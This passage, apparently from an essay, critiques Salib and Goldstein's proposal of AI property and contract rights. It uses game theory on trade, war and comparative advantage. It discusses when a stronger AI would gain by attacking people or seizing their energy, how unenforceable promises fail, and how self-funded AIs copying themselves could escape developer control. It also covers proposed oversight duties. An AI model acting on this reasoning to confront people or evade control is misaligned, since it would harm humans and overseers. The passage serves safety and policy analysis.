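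Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction $d$ less than the one before, an endless series is worth only

$$\frac{3}{d}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if $d$ is below 0.06%. The value of daily trades could then fall by about 20% a year, which seems realistic, but the value of monthly trades could fall by only about 0.7% a year. The discount also has to include the chance that trade ends for another reason, such as a new AI that doesn't need people.

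Even when peace pays better, each side still has to trust the other. If one side attacks, the other gets nothing by trading and 1,000 by fighting back. Let $V$ be the total value of peaceful trade to each side, and $p$ the chance that the other side also chooses peace. Trading is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{1000}{V - 4000}$$

If the two sides expect 1,667 trades, $V$ is 5,001, and each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace. With 2,000 trades, $V$ is 6,000 and the required confidence falls to 50%. With 10,000 trades it is about 4%. Trade therefore has to be worth much more than an attack before it makes peace likely. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different game. In that game, conflict is the only stable outcome if the AI gains by confrontation. If it doesn't, peace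 and conflict can both be stable.

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They point out that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence, and that Israelis in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace after receiving Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade. This is reasonable evidence that trade encourages peace between groups of people, but it may not apply to AIs, which could copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

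### What people could offer in return

Hendrycks doubted that reciprocity would protect people once AIs could get what they needed from each other. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they give up less by doing those jobs than an AI would. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She does better by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI might pay people to look after its servers because its own computing power is worth more elsewhere.

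Whether people are useful to an AI depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, people are useful because they don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal for AI rights would then fail, and that the AI would do best to take the energy and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that once computers can do all valuable work, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. If that computing power costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than about $1 an hour for the same work, even if the person needs $5 an hour to survive. People who own land, machines or shares could live on other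 income, but a stronger AI might take their property.

*Comparative Advantage and AI* raises the more basic objection that the theory of comparative advantage compares trading only with being left alone, so it doesn't show that trading is better than killing the other side and taking what it has. Salib and Goldstein answer that war is destructive. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than 40%.

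In the same example, if the AI becomes stronger and its chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and people can expect 8%. Peace is still better for both, but people can now get at most 28%. If people foresee this, they may prefer to fight while they still have an even chance, unless trade will increase total resources by at least 43%. The AI could promise to keep the old terms, but nobody could enforce the promise once the AI was stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies this reasoning, which comes from the study of war, to the hope that people and AI will go on benefiting each other.

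Salib and Goldstein propose two responses. People could make an attack less attractive to AIs, for example by preparing to cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. They could also give AIs duties along with rights, such as a duty to let regulators monitor how they use their computing power and a duty not to improve themselves without oversight. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, because AIs could then quickly outnumber people.

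The limit on copying matters most for selection. An AI that can own property can pay for its own electricity and computing power, so it no longer needs a developer or customer to keep it running. If it could also spend its earnings on copies of itself, the AIs that earned most would become the most common, whether or not they served people. Giving AIs contract and property rights without controlling copying could therefore turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem scenario, even if every AI kept every contract it signed.
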